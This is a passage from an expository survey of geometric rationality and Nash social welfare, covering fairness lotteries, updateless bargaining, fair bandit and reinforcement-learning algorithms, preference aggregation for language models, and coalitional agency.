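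Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, explain the objection with a donated kidney. Two patients need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. Many people think the doctor should hold a lottery. But if either patient getting the kidney has utility u, the lottery's expected utility is 1/2·u + 1/2·u = u, the same as giving the kidney straight to the first patient. Diamond thought the lottery was better because it gives both patients a "fair shake". Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, discussed a parent who would rather toss a coin than choose which child gets an item that can't be shared. Fudenberg and Levine, in *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, show that even very weak requirements of fair chances conflict with independence.

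Multiplying utilities supports Diamond's judgement, since the product of the patients' gains is zero if either has no chance of the kidney.

Bradley and Stefánsson also found a more general condition. If everyone has the same attitude to risk, and the planner never goes against what is better for everyone, a lottery is better exactly when the planner is more averse to inequality than the individuals are to risk. Suppose one person will get $90 and another $10, and both value money in proportion to its amount. Each would accept a certain $50 in exchange for an even chance of the two sums. A planner who multiplies utilities considers the unequal division as good as $30 each, since 30 · 30 = 90 · 10. The planner should therefore toss a coin to decide who gets which sum. If utility is instead the square root of money, the $50 falls to $40 but the $30 stays the same, so the planner should still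 toss the coin. For any two people with the same utility function, the amount each would accept comes from the arithmetic mean of the two utilities, and the planner's amount comes from their geometric mean, which is never larger.

But the product also recommends a lottery in cases that Diamond's argument doesn't cover. Suppose the kidney would give one patient ten more years of life and the other only one. If the first patient gets it with probability p, and we measure each patient's expected gain in years over not getting the kidney, the product is 10p · (1 − p), which is still largest at p = 1/2. Changing the units of one patient's utility doesn't affect the best p, which protects against utility monsters but also makes the doctor ignore how much more the first patient has to gain. Few people who support a lottery between equal claims would support a 50/50 lottery here.

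Nor does accepting Diamond's judgement commit anyone to multiplying. Segal, in *Randomization and fairness axioms and objections*, describes a theory that Epstein and Segal published in 1992. It replaces society's independence axiom with two conditions about options that are equally good for society:

- If a biased coin decides between them, it doesn't matter which side of the coin goes with which option.
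- If somebody prefers one of them, a fair coin toss between them is better than either.

The product for Alice and Bob satisfies the first condition, and also the second whenever both expect more than zero. With three people, the product can violate the first condition. Gains of (1, 1, 4) and (2, 2, 1) both have a product of 4. A coin weighted 75% toward (1, 1, 4) raises the product of expected gains to 5.08, while one weighted 75% toward (2, 2, 1) raises it to 5.36.

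Bradley and Stefánsson prefer another explanation, in which a chance is a good that loses value as one gets more of it. Suppose a half chance of the kidney is worth 60% as much to each patient as the kidney itself. Two half chances are then worth 1.2 times as much as one kidney, so even a planner who adds up what is good for people should hold the lottery. Diamond's example is therefore much better evidence against independence, or against a narrow description of outcomes, than for multiplying utilities.

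### Selling the couple a switch

The usual objection to violating independence is that it lets others exploit you. Suppose Alice and Bob choose Atlanta as their fallback and Bob doesn't get the job. Someone then offers to let them move to Boston for a penny. If they compare the two cities afresh, Boston scores 0.175 and Atlanta 0.15, so they pay. They end up in Boston with a penny less, although they could have made Boston their fallback for free.

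Foreseeing their later choice doesn't solve the couple's problem. In a version based on Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments*, a seller approaches them before they hear about the job and offers to make their Atlanta fallback binding for a fee. If they refuse and California falls through, they will be offered a free switch to Boston. They know they would accept it, so refusing the first offer would make Boston their fallback. To prevent this, they would agree to a fee that lowers each person's utility by up to about 0.045, whatever happens with the job. Yet they could have kept the Atlanta fallback without a fee by refusing both offers.

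The couple's preference for lotteries is a problem even without a seller. Suppose California was never a possibility, and they draw lots and get Boston. If they compare their options afresh, another draw scores 0.189 and Boston scores 0.175, so they should draw again. The same happens if they get Atlanta, so they never move. A child who loses a coin toss could likewise argue for another toss, because the parent still prefers tossing a coin to giving the prize to the other child.

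Garrabrant replies that the couple don't want to switch. They are updateless, meaning that they choose a whole policy as if they hadn't observed anything yet, and keep to it afterwards. When they learn that California is impossible, they still take into account the worlds where Bob got the job. They still compare 0.498 with 0.435, so they refuse to pay for Boston. A reader was confused about what "prefer" means for a couple who prefer Boston to Atlanta but turn down the switch. Garrabrant answered that Atlanta alone is not good enough for Bob to be fair, but a plan of California or else Atlanta is.

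Machina had similarly objected that exploitation arguments assume a choice should depend only on what is still possible, and so take for granted much of what critics of independence reject. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) calls this argument quite compelling. Gustafsson disagrees in *Money-Pump Arguments*. He argues that if the couple's preferences already cover everything they care about, and they now prefer Boston, going to Atlanta means choosing against their own preferences. If they say they prefer to keep to the plan, he replies that having made a plan is not by itself a reason to follow it. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues that people may value a prospect in its own right and not just for its possible outcomes. In that case, doing badly in a series of choices doesn't show that they are irrational.

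Alice and Bob can give a better reason than the plan itself, namely that the plan gave each of them a fair prospect. But that reason requires them to keep caring about prospects they no longer have.

### Keeping track of worlds that did not happen

Suppose two couples have the same tastes, and neither can now go to California. The husband in the first couple had an 80% chance of getting the job, and the husband in the second had a 3% chance. If each couple has to choose a single city, the first should move to Atlanta and the second to Boston, although they face the same choice. An updateless couple therefore has to remember both what might have happened and how likely it was.

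Garrabrant also imagines that the couple never discussed a fallback, so Alice can't appeal to an agreement. Bob got the job and they decided to go, but then all the money for saving the world disappeared overnight and his employer withdrew the offer. They might now ask which fallback they would have chosen in advance, and move to Atlanta. But the answer depends on how far in advance they imagine choosing. A week before they heard, the chance of California may have been 80%. A year earlier, it may have been 1%, in which case the best fallback would have been a lottery with only a 40% chance of Atlanta.

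Gustafsson raises this problem for ex ante prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to people whose expected well-being is lower. If we express that extra weight by taking logarithms and count everyone equally, we get the same formula as Garrabrant's rule. One proposal is to calculate everyone's expectations from the first choice an agent faced. This fails when different people make the later choices, because each of them calculates from a different starting point. Another proposal is to calculate from the beginning of time, but some people might never have existed, and it is unclear what well-being they could have expected.

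Keeping to a plan can also seem unfair once people know how things have turned out. In the earlier example, two people preferred tossing a coin for a utility of 1 to having 0.4 each, but choosing afresh after the toss left them both with 0.4. Gustafsson shows that ex ante prioritarianism leads to such cases however strongly it favours the worse-off. An updateless pair avoids the loss by sticking to the result of the toss. But once the coin has landed, they knowingly deny the unlucky person 0.4 to give the lucky one an extra 0.6. Gustafsson thinks this conflicts with the concern for the worse-off that motivates prioritarianism.

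Alice and Bob's case is less severe because choosing afresh lowers Alice's prospects from 0.6 to 0.5 but raises Bob's from 0.83 to 0.87. Without a seller, the argument for keeping to the plan is that it is fairer to Alice rather than better for both.

### Putting fairness into the outcomes

The philosopher John Broome and others have responded to Diamond by including how a decision is made in the description of its outcome. Suppose a parent must decide whether a son or a daughter gets a car. Either outcome could have a utility of 10.1 if the parent tosses a coin, but only 10 if the parent chooses directly. The coin toss then has the higher expected utility, so the parent can prefer it without violating independence.

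A reader of Garrabrant's story suggested something similar, making the couple's utility depend on whether Bob gets the offer. But to reproduce their choices, their utility must also depend on his chance of getting it. When Bob gets no offer, they choose Boston over Atlanta if he never had a chance of the job, but Atlanta over Boston if he had an 80% chance. Similarly, the parent presumably shouldn't get the full bonus for using a coin that favours the son 99 times out of 100.

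Including chances in the descriptions of outcomes makes it harder to apply the VNM axioms, which require preferences over every lottery on the same outcomes. For example, "Atlanta, after an 80% chance of California" cannot be a prize in a lottery that gives only a 10% chance of California. Bradley and Stefánsson agree that fairness calls for careful descriptions, but point out that this doesn't settle how to describe the outcomes, or whether we can do so without contradiction.

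We also need a limit on what counts as a different outcome, because otherwise no pattern of choices could violate independence. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson treats two outcomes as the same if rationality requires us to be indifferent between them. By this standard, getting a kidney by lottery and getting it through favouritism are plausibly different outcomes. It is less obvious that living in Atlanta is a different outcome if Bob nearly got a job elsewhere.

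Bob could reasonably argue that narrowly losing California should count in his favour now that he is about to lose Boston too. Another reader thought it natural to give more to whichever spouse has had worse luck. The couple can do this by taking the geometric mean within each outcome, then averaging arithmetically over the possible outcomes. The geometric means are 0.71 for California, 0.42 for Boston and 0.39 for Atlanta, so Boston is the better fallback whatever the chance of California. This satisfies independence but removes any reason to draw lots.

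### Compensating Alice

Someone else proposed that the couple move to Boston and that Bob compensate Alice. Garrabrant agreed that if they could transfer utility at a fixed rate, they should maximize the total at that rate and use side payments. The story is about where to live for life because it isn't obvious that anything could compensate for that. With the utilities above, Bob gains 0.2 from Boston and Alice loses 0.5, so each unit he gives up would have to be worth more than 2.5 units to her. If he could compensate her fully at that rate, insisting on Atlanta would leave them both worse off than they need to be, but if he couldn't, the conflict would remain.

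### Preferences or a decision rule?

One critic argued that the couple have a procedure for making joint decisions rather than preferences, and that such a procedure may be sensible even if it lacks properties we expect of a person's preferences. The critic objected that calling it a kind of rationality misleads people into thinking it refutes expected utility theory, and that established names such as "Nash bargaining" already exist. The critic also cited Harsanyi's theorem as proof that only a utilitarian rule could represent a group's preferences.

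The complaint about names is reasonable, but the appeal to Harsanyi is circular. Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the group satisfies independence, so it can't show that a group must satisfy it to have preferences.

Garrabrant asked why Bob could have preferences if the couple could not. Part of Bob may want the job while another part wants to settle down. If these parts have separate claims, as spouses do, a plan can be unfair to one of them, and Bob may have the same reason as the couple to violate independence. But the kidney example depends on a second patient who would have no chance without the lottery. A person who lives alone and likes two cities equally can pick one without tossing a coin and without being unfair to anyone.

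## Nash social welfare in bandits and reinforcement learning

A program that assigns treatments or recommends articles has to learn what its options are worth by trying them on people, whereas Alice and Bob already know what each city is worth to them. Computer scientists have studied such programs using an objective called Nash social welfare, which is the product or geometric mean of several people's rewards. They multiply rewards across the members of a group if every action affects the same group, or across rounds if each round serves a new person.

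### One action that affects everyone

*Fair Algorithms for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits*, by Hossain, Micha and Shah, extends the bandit problem to N people and K arms. Each pull gives every person a separate reward between 0 and 1. Suppose there are two people and two arms, where one arm always gives them rewards of (1, 0) and the other (0, 1). As with the two kidney patients, the product of their expected rewards is largest when each arm is equally likely to be pulled, while the sum is 1 regardless of the probabilities.

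Now suppose four people benefit only from the first arm and six only from the second. The sum is largest if the program always pulls the second arm. If p is the probability of pulling the first arm, the product is p^4 · (1 − p)^6, which is largest at p = 0.4, so the minority gets its arm 40% of the time.

Hossain and colleagues measured regret as the shortfall from the best possible product, added up over T rounds. They adapted three standard algorithms:

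- Explore-First pulls every arm a fixed number of times, then keeps to the probabilities with the highest estimated product.
- Epsilon-Greedy spreads its exploration over all the rounds, so it doesn't need to know T in advance.
- UCB, short for "upper confidence bound", adds a bonus for uncertainty to the estimated product, which favours arms it has rarely tried.

Ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret of the first two algorithms grows no faster than N^(2/3) · K^(1/3) · T^(2/3), and UCB's no faster than N·K·√T. If the number of rounds increases a thousandfold, the first bound rises a hundredfold and the second about 32-fold. No algorithm can improve on √T in general, but Hossain and colleagues knew of no efficient way to compute UCB's choice in each round. *An Efficient Algorithm for Fair Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandit with Low Regret* (2022) provided an efficient version with the same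 √T growth. In its experiments with few people and arms, the older algorithm sometimes did better over fewer than 10,000 rounds, but the new one was ahead by about round 25,000.

These guarantees are weaker than they look, because a product of many numbers below 1 is tiny. In the example with ten people, the best possible product is 0.4^4 · 0.6^6, or about 0.0012, so a program that ignored the minority for 1,000 rounds would have a total regret of only 1.2. With the geometric mean instead, the best value is 0.51 and the same program has a regret of 510.

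Zhang, Deo-Campo Vuong and Luo (2024), in *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization*, used the geometric mean for this reason. It ranks fixed policies in the same order as the product, but it is much harder to learn with. Their algorithm's regret grows as T^((N−1)/N), and they proved that no algorithm can lower that exponent. For ten people, a thousand times as many rounds produce about 500 times as much regret, so the average loss per round only halves. The geometric mean is hard to learn with because it rises very steeply near zero. If nine people get 1 and the tenth gets 0.0001 instead of 0, it rises from 0 to about 0.4, so a tiny error in estimating one person's reward can change it greatly.

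Zhang and colleagues showed that no algorithm can keep regret from growing in proportion to T if rewards can change arbitrarily from round to round and the algorithm sees only the rewards of the arm it pulled. A small example suggests why. In each round, the first and second arms each give 1 to one of two people, picked by a coin toss, and a third arm gives both people 0.3. If the first two arms always reward different people, the algorithm should mix them equally and never pull the third. If they always reward the same person, it should pull the third arm about 71% of the time. It can't distinguish the two cases because it never sees two arms in the same round. If it can see every arm's rewards after each round, regret can again be held to the √T rate.

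In *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026) question whether the product should apply to rewards. They imagine two children in a car. One always gets the second-best seat, while the other alternates between the front seat and the worst one. Their average enjoyment may be similar, but only one of them ever sits in front. Caiata and colleagues would instead maximize the product of people's "decision shares", the probabilities that the program pulls each person's favourite arm. They proved that this gives each of N people control over 1/N of the program's choices.

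This can leave everyone worse off. Suppose we add an arm that pays (0.8, 0.8) to the ones that pay (1, 0) and (0, 1). Multiplying rewards selects the new arm every time. Multiplying decision shares never selects it, because it is nobody's favourite, so both people expect 0.5 instead of 0.8. Thompson sampling maximizes the same product, with hypotheses in place of people, and a Thompson sampler never passes at the suitcase lock for the same reason. Caiata and colleagues accept such losses in order to give everyone an equal say, and found them small in their experiments, but both people in this example would vote to give up their equal say.

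### One person per round

Barman, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits*, multiplied over rounds instead. Their main example is a clinical trial in which each round is a new patient. The same treatment is best for everyone, so the conflict is between patients treated early, while the doctors are still learning, and those treated later. If μ* is the average reward of the best arm, and m₁, m₂ and so on are the patients' expected rewards, then

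Nash regret = μ* − (m₁ · m₂ · … · m_T)^(1/T)

Average regret has the same form, with the arithmetic mean in place of the geometric one, so it is never larger than Nash regret.

Suppose that 100 patients need treatment, one drug cures 80% and another cures 1%. In both of the following plans, the doctors expect to give the bad drug to ten people:

| Plan | Average regret | Nash regret |
|---|---|---|
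| The first 10 patients get the bad drug | 0.079 | 0.284 |
| A coin decides for each of the first 20 patients | 0.079 | 0.102 |

Average regret is the same for both plans, but Nash regret is much lower for the coin, because the coin gives everyone more than a tiny chance of a cure. Expected rewards are calculated before the coin toss here, as in Garrabrant's rule for groups.

Barman and colleagues gave an algorithm for k arms whose Nash regret is at most proportional to √(k · log T / T). Even average regret, a less strict standard, can't shrink faster than √(k/T) in the worst case, so the Nash regret guarantee is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible.

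Ordinary UCB gives no such guarantee. With 1,000 patients, one drug that always works and another whose average reward is (2e)^(−1000), practically zero, UCB gives the useless drug to only about a dozen patients, but in almost perfectly predictable rounds. Each of those patients therefore has an expected reward of at most e^(−1000), which becomes a factor of at most 1/e after taking the 1,000th root. Seven such patients are enough to push the Nash regret above 0.999. If a coin flip had chosen the drug for 24 patients instead, about a dozen would still have received the useless one, but the Nash regret would have been below 0.02.

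The algorithm therefore starts by choosing arms at random, which gives each early patient at least a 1/k chance of getting the best one. It then switches to a modified UCB rule in which the bonus for uncertainty also depends on the arm's estimated reward.

*Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits* (Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury, 2025) showed that only the first of these changes is necessary. Its algorithm explores at random until some arm's estimated reward is large compared with the uncertainty about it, then runs ordinary UCB. This achieves nearly the same bound, and also allows individual rewards to be negative as long as no arm's average is. In a simulation with 50 arms, its Nash regret fell much faster than the earlier algorithm's.

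The same program works for other averages. A *power mean* raises each number to the power p, takes the arithmetic mean and then takes the p-th root. Setting p = 1 gives the arithmetic mean and p = −1 the harmonic mean. The power mean approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p goes to minus infinity. For negative p, Sarkar and colleagues bound the regret by roughly |p| · k^((|p|+1)/2) / √T, or by k/√T when p = −1. With ten arms, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound falls below 1 after about 10 rounds for the geometric mean, 100 for the harmonic mean and 90,000 for p = −3. They take this increase as a sign that stricter fairness makes learning harder, but they have not proved that a better algorithm is impossible.

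*Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury, 2026) extended the approach to options described by d features. It reduced the bound on Nash regret from about d^(5/4)/√T to d/√T, which settled an open question and matches the best possible dependence on d. For 100 features, the bound drops by a factor of about three. The new method also outperformed the previous one on problems built from two web-search datasets.

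Ghosh (2026), in *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits*, objects to taking expectations before multiplying. A clinical trial happens only once, so Ghosh first takes the geometric mean over the arms that the patients actually get, then averages over the ways the trial could have gone. By this measure, the coin in the table has a regret of 0.281, almost as bad as the 0.284 for giving the bad drug to the first ten patients. Ghosh's algorithm explores by trying the arms in rotation and still achieves the √(k/T) rate up to logarithmic factors, both on average and with high probability in a single trial.

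The stricter measure requires every arm to have an average reward above zero. Otherwise, a single patient who gets a worthless drug makes the product zero, and a program can't discover that a drug is worthless without trying it. Barman and colleagues had also considered this measure, but preferred to assess each patient's prospects in advance. Neither measure multiplies the patients' actual results. If either did, one uncured patient would reduce the trial's welfare to zero, even if everyone had received the best drug.

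All these results depend on what a reward of zero means. Suppose that half of all patients recover without treatment, and that one drug raises this to 51% and another to 80%. If we count recoveries, the weaker drug is worth about 64% as much as the stronger one. If we count only the improvement over no treatment, it is worth about 3% as much, and testing it on patients looks far worse.

### Several rewards over time

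In a bandit problem, the same arms are available in every round. Reinforcement learning covers the more general case in which actions also change the program's next situation, or *state*. The program searches for a policy with a high *return*, the total reward over a whole run, often with later rewards discounted.

The usual methods rely on the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state is the highest sum, over the available actions, of the immediate reward and the value of the next state. Past rewards add the same amount to every option, so the program can choose well without remembering how it reached its current state.

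This fails when the goal is a high product of several people's returns. Suppose that in the last step the program can give 3 to the first person or 2 to the second. If their totals so far are (4, 1), the options lead to (7, 1) and (4, 3), with products of 7 and 12, so it should help the second person. If the totals are (1, 4), the options lead to (4, 4) and (1, 6), so it should help the first. The state and available actions are the same in both cases, so a good policy has to depend on the rewards so far, and no single number can describe the value of the state.

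Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a delivery company whose program maximizes the number of deliveries by neglecting some neighbourhoods. When the engineers increase the reward for serving those neighbourhoods, the program neglects others. Fan and colleagues propose maximizing the Nash social welfare of all customers' returns, but this could mean two things. Suppose a company can serve one of two customers each day for two days, and each delivery is worth 1 to the customer who gets it:

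| Policy | Welfare of expected returns | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Serve the first customer both days | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin once and serve the winner both days | 1 | 0 |
| Toss a coin each day | 1 | 0.5 |
| Alternate | 1 | 1 |

As with the coin toss for a prize, the middle column averages over each person's chances first, while the last column averages within each result first. Randomizing therefore scores as high as alternating only in the middle column. Fan and colleagues chose expected welfare to avoid calling a policy fair when it treats someone unfairly in every run.

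Maximizing expected welfare is computationally harder than maximizing the welfare of expected returns. Earlier researchers had found an efficient way to do the latter when there are few enough states to list. Fan and colleagues proved that for expected welfare, no efficient method can always come arbitrarily close to the best policy unless P = NP. Their proof treats dividing indivisible items as a special case, in which the items arrive one at a time and each action gives the current item to somebody. The best policy then produces the division with the highest product of utilities, which was already known to be hard to approximate.

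Their algorithm adapts Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of the estimated return from each action in each state. It makes two changes:

1. Each entry in the table is a list with one estimated return per person. When the program updates an entry, it assumes that it will continue with whichever next action has the highest estimated welfare.
2. When the program acts, it adds each person's rewards so far to the estimates and picks the action with the highest welfare for the combined totals.

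Fan and colleagues proved that the table's values converge, but they may not lead to the best policy. Suppose the options from some state would add (3, 0), (0, 2) or (1, 1). The entries for earlier states are calculated as if the program will choose (1, 1), which has the highest product on its own. But if the program reaches that state with totals of (4, 1), it will choose (0, 2), so the earlier entries were based on the wrong choice.

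In two simulated environments, the algorithm achieved substantially higher expected welfare than three alternatives. One maximized the best fixed weighted sum of the returns. Another chose randomly among policies that were each ideal for one person, using the best probabilities. The third used the algorithm's table but ignored past rewards when acting, and its poorer results suggest that remembering past rewards matters in practice as well as in theory.

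*Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proved that a program learning in this setting, with n people and runs of H steps, can have regret as large as about n · (H/2)^n · √T after T runs, ignoring the numbers of states and actions. With ten steps per run, each additional person multiplies this by more than five. Much of the growth comes from measuring welfare by the product of the returns, which can itself be as large as H^n, so the result doesn't show that fairness to many people is exponentially hard to learn.

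### Conflicting preferences in language models

Companies often train language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that training one reward model on everyone's comparisons combines their preferences by an implicit rule.

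The name of one alternative, *Nash learning from human feedback*, refers to Nash equilibrium, not the Nash bargaining solution. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) describes it as a game between two copies of a model, each trying to give the answer that people prefer. If 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, both copies always give A. Maximizing Nash social welfare, with a utility of 1 for getting one's preferred answer and 0 otherwise, would give A 60% of the time and B 40%.

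Recent proposals for handling disagreement have used objectives other than Nash welfare. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) maximizes the sum of utilities, with optional limits on harm that can be extended to protect whoever is worst off. It illustrates the effects with human preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model answers.

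*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method that aims for high average utility within every group and needs only one comparison from each person. The paper measures *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the average utility of the best fixed mix of answers to that of the mix the model learned, so 1 is perfect. In experiments with people's ratings of coffee and with artificial ratings, the method had lower distortion than Nash learning from human feedback in every group, and substantially lower distortion in the worst-off group. The model can give different answers to different groups, which avoids much of the conflict that a product of utilities is supposed to settle. That doesn't help when everyone must share the same answer, such as a public policy.

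*Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (2026) comes closer to Garrabrant's rule because it applies Nash social welfare to bandit problems in which many users compare pairs of options. Doing the same for language models would raise the zero-point problem again. In the Bradley–Terry model, which reward models commonly use, the chance that someone prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Comparisons therefore don't determine which score counts as zero, but that choice can change which answer has the highest product of users' scores.

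Developers could measure each group's gains relative to the model's answers before preference training. However, groups that the model already served well might then have little to gain, and small gains weigh heavily when gains are multiplied.

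## Reception in agent foundations: weighted sums, coalitions and updateless bargaining

Researchers in agent foundations, the theoretical study of how agents should reason and choose, have praised Garrabrant's series more than they have used it. In LessWrong's review of posts from 2022, one reviewer thought, without much confidence, that the series had a decent chance of being the year's most important contribution. The reviewer wrote that good reasons to do something like Kelly betting even without logarithmic returns would greatly change their plans for their own life and their view of how humanity should allocate its resources. They were sad to have seen so little built on the series and didn't know how to check whether its ideas were right. Someone else, who also ranked it among the year's best work, suggested that few people had engaged with it because the formal relation between sums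 and products looks simple but is hard to understand.

### Groups made of groups

In December 2025, a LessWrong writer who was intrigued by the ideas but found the original posts hard to follow rebuilt the theory step by step. The writer started with ordinary expected utility maximizers and let them form a team by Nash bargaining. The writer then treated the team as a single agent, which works until two such teams want to cooperate.

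Suppose that each team's score is the product of its members' gains. If the teams score S and T with a deal and s and t without one, Nash bargaining between them maximizes

(S − s) · (T − t) = S·T − s·T − t·S + s·t

If all the members bargained as one large group, they would maximize S·T. The last term is constant, but the two middle terms can change the decision.

For example, suppose three people can divide 12 units of utility among themselves in any way. If each measures gains from zero, they get 4 each. Now suppose two of them are a team that could make 2 units for each member without the third person. If each member gets x, the team's score is x², so the bargain maximizes (x² − 4)·(12 − 2x). Each member of the team gets about 4.31, and the third person gets 3.38.

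The result also depends on whether we write the team's score as the product x² or as the geometric mean x, because taking the square root before subtracting the fallback gives a different answer from taking it afterwards. If we use the geometric mean, with a fallback of 2, and give the team twice the third person's weight, each member gets 4.67.

Hal and Tess, the two Kelly bettors, avoided this problem because their zero point was having no money, both separately and together. On the writer's reading of the series, Garrabrant had hoped the theory would work the same way at every scale. With the extra terms, it matters how people are grouped. For instance, a neighbourhood with its own needs may do better by negotiating as a unit.

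The writer also wanted agents that are geometric at every level, with no expected utility maximizers at the bottom. The simplest parts would each count something, but many agents, such as thermostats, aim for a set amount instead of as much as possible. For a body that should stay at 98.6°F, the writer multiplied the scores of two parts, t and 197.2 − t, where t is the temperature. The first part might favor warmth to prevent fungal infections, and the second might favor cooling to avoid heat stroke. The product peaks at 98.6, but above 197.2 the second score is negative and the construction fails.

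### The same bargain as a weighted sum

The main objection to geometric rationality is that a group can bargain efficiently while still maximizing expected utility. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* predicts that AI systems will coordinate much more easily than people can, for example by merging into one agent with a combined utility function. People had discussed such mergers since at least 2009. If the merged agent maximizes a weighted sum of the original agents' utilities, it satisfies all the VNM axioms, including independence.

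A weighted sum can reproduce a Nash bargain. Suppose two parties, A and B, can reach any utilities u and v with v ≤ 12 − u². If they have equal bargaining power, they maximize u·(12 − u²), which is largest at u = 2 and v = 8. An agent that maximized 4u + v would make the same choice, because 4u + 12 − u² also peaks at u = 2.

In general, if party i has bargaining power pᵢ and gains nᵢ from the Nash bargain, its weight in the sum is

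wᵢ = pᵢ / nᵢ

Here the weights are 0.5/2 = 0.25 and 0.5/8 = 0.0625, a ratio of 4 to 1. Garrabrant's theorem, which divides each person's utility by its value at the Nash point, already implies this formula.

The objection applies to any efficient bargain, not just Nash's. If the parties can randomize, the frontier of the feasible set never bends inwards, so at any Pareto-optimal point we can draw a straight line (or a flat surface, if there are more than two parties) that touches the set without cutting through it. The slope of the line gives weights for which no feasible point has a larger weighted sum than that point.

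StrivingForLegibility proved a converse while developing "geometric utilitarianism", which combines people's utilities by a weighted geometric mean. Suppose that an outcome with positive gains nᵢ has the largest weighted sum for some weights wᵢ. It then also has the largest weighted geometric mean if we set

pᵢ = wᵢ·nᵢ / (w₁·n₁ + w₂·n₂ + …)

StrivingForLegibility's proof follows an imaginary robot that flies through the space of possible utilities in the direction that raises the geometric mean fastest, until it hits the flat surface and slides along it to the chosen outcome. Garrabrant's corrected theorem gives a shorter proof. If we divide each person's utility by nᵢ, the chosen outcome gives everyone a utility of 1 and still has the largest weighted sum, now with weights pᵢ, so it must be the Nash point for those weights.

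Neither theorem shows that one method is better, because we can choose weights afterwards to justify almost any efficient outcome. Giving A 0.1 and B 11.99 also maximizes a weighted product if A has less than 0.2% of the bargaining power. The methods make different predictions only if we fix the weights beforehand.

### Straight frontiers

Suppose A and B have ten cakes to divide, and each values cake in proportion to its amount. An agent that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities gives all the cakes to whoever has the larger weight. If the weights are equal, it is indifferent between all divisions, so the smallest bribe could persuade it to give everything to one party. An agent that maximizes the weighted product gives each of them five cakes when the weights are equal. Raising A's weight from 49% to 51% moves all ten cakes from B to A if the agent maximizes the sum, but only a fifth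 of a cake if it maximizes the product.

For this reason, StrivingForLegibility would read Harsanyi's theorem as an impossibility result. If a group must maximize a weighted sum and the trade-off is linear, no weights give a compromise that both parties would insist on.

Defenders of merging have a simple answer. A and B can agree to toss a fair coin, then build an agent that cares only about A's cakes after heads or only about B's after tails. Both expect five cakes, and whichever agent they build satisfies the axioms. Only the founders have a preference for tossing the coin. (If the straight part of the frontier runs into curves instead of ending at corners, no weights pick out exactly its ends, but the founders can get as close as they like.)

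Variation in yields can even replace the coin. Suppose that a batch of ingredients makes either 11 cakes of the kind A likes or 10 of the kind B likes on half of all days, and the reverse on the other days. An agent with equal weights makes whichever kind yields more cakes that day. Each party then expects 5.5 cakes a day, compared with 5.25 if they split every batch equally.

StrivingForLegibility also applied the geometric mean to conflicts within a person. Someone whose concern for birds has 5% of the bargaining power would spend $50 out of $1,000 on saving them, whether a dollar saves one bird or ten. This might explain why people's willingness to pay to protect birds from oil ponds rises less than proportionally with the number saved. But keeping the budget fixed is a doubtful recommendation, since being able to save ten times as many birds per dollar seems a good reason to reconsider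 it.

### When the options change

A merged agent with fixed weights also behaves differently from parties who bargain again whenever their options change. Suppose the earlier options, with v at most 12 − u², are those of a lean year, and that in a rich year B can get up to 48 − u². An agent that keeps the lean year's weights of 4 to 1 still gives A 2 in the rich year, while B gets 44. If A and B bargained again, they would get 4 and 32, and the corresponding weights would be 8 to 1. By the converse formula, keeping the old weights amounts to cutting A's bargaining power from 50% to 15%.

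If lean and rich years are equally likely and the parties know this, they have a third possibility, which is to make a single bargain over what to do in both:

| Method | Lean year (A, B) | Rich year (A, B) | Average (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the weights of 4 to 1 | 2, 8 | 2, 44 | 2, 26 |
| Bargain afresh each year | 2, 8 | 4, 32 | 3, 20 |
| One bargain in advance | 3.16, 2 | 3.16, 38 | 3.16, 20 |

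Bargaining afresh each year is wasteful, because a single bargain in advance gives A more on average and B no less. For each unit of utility A gains, B gives up about 4 units at the lean year's bargain and about 8 at the rich year's. Both can therefore benefit if A takes a little more in lean years and a little less in rich ones. Every efficient plan uses the same weights in both years, and the single bargain weights A's utility about 6.3 times as heavily as B's.

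Maximizing the product of the parties' gains is compatible with maximizing a weighted sum if the parties can list all their future options. They can maximize the product once to set the weights, and then let a merged agent maximize the sum. The two approaches differ when something unforeseen happens. The merged agent keeps its weights even if the new options give one party nearly all the benefit, whereas parties who maximize the product again would change them. In Garrabrant's story of the married couple, the chance of moving to California shifts the weights between the spouses in this way.

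### Coalitional agency

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, argued in 2025 that realistic groups can't foresee enough to merge safely. Ngo wanted a "scale-free" theory of agency, one that applies equally to parts of a person, people, companies and countries. In Ngo's *coalitional agency*, an agent is a coalition of subagents that compete and cooperate, and each subagent is a smaller coalition.

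Ngo cited Garrabrant's rejection of independence and gave two related reasons against merging agents into one that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities. First, once Alice and Bob have merged, nothing in the new agent separately protects either one's interests. Second, the parties usually have to ask each other what their utilities are, so each has a reason to lie. If they toss a coin to decide whose interests the new agent will serve, the loser has a strong incentive to break the agreement.

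Instead of bargaining over outcomes, Ngo would have the parties bargain over a procedure that they can still use in situations they haven't imagined. Ideally it would be *incentive-compatible*, meaning that each party does best by following it honestly. The best-known example is dividing a cake by letting one person cut and the other choose. For a whole agent, Ngo proposed three procedures:

- To form beliefs, subagents trade in a prediction market.
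- To choose actions, they bid for the right to carry out a plan and receive the resulting reward. A subagent that overstates its plan's value risks paying more than it gets back.
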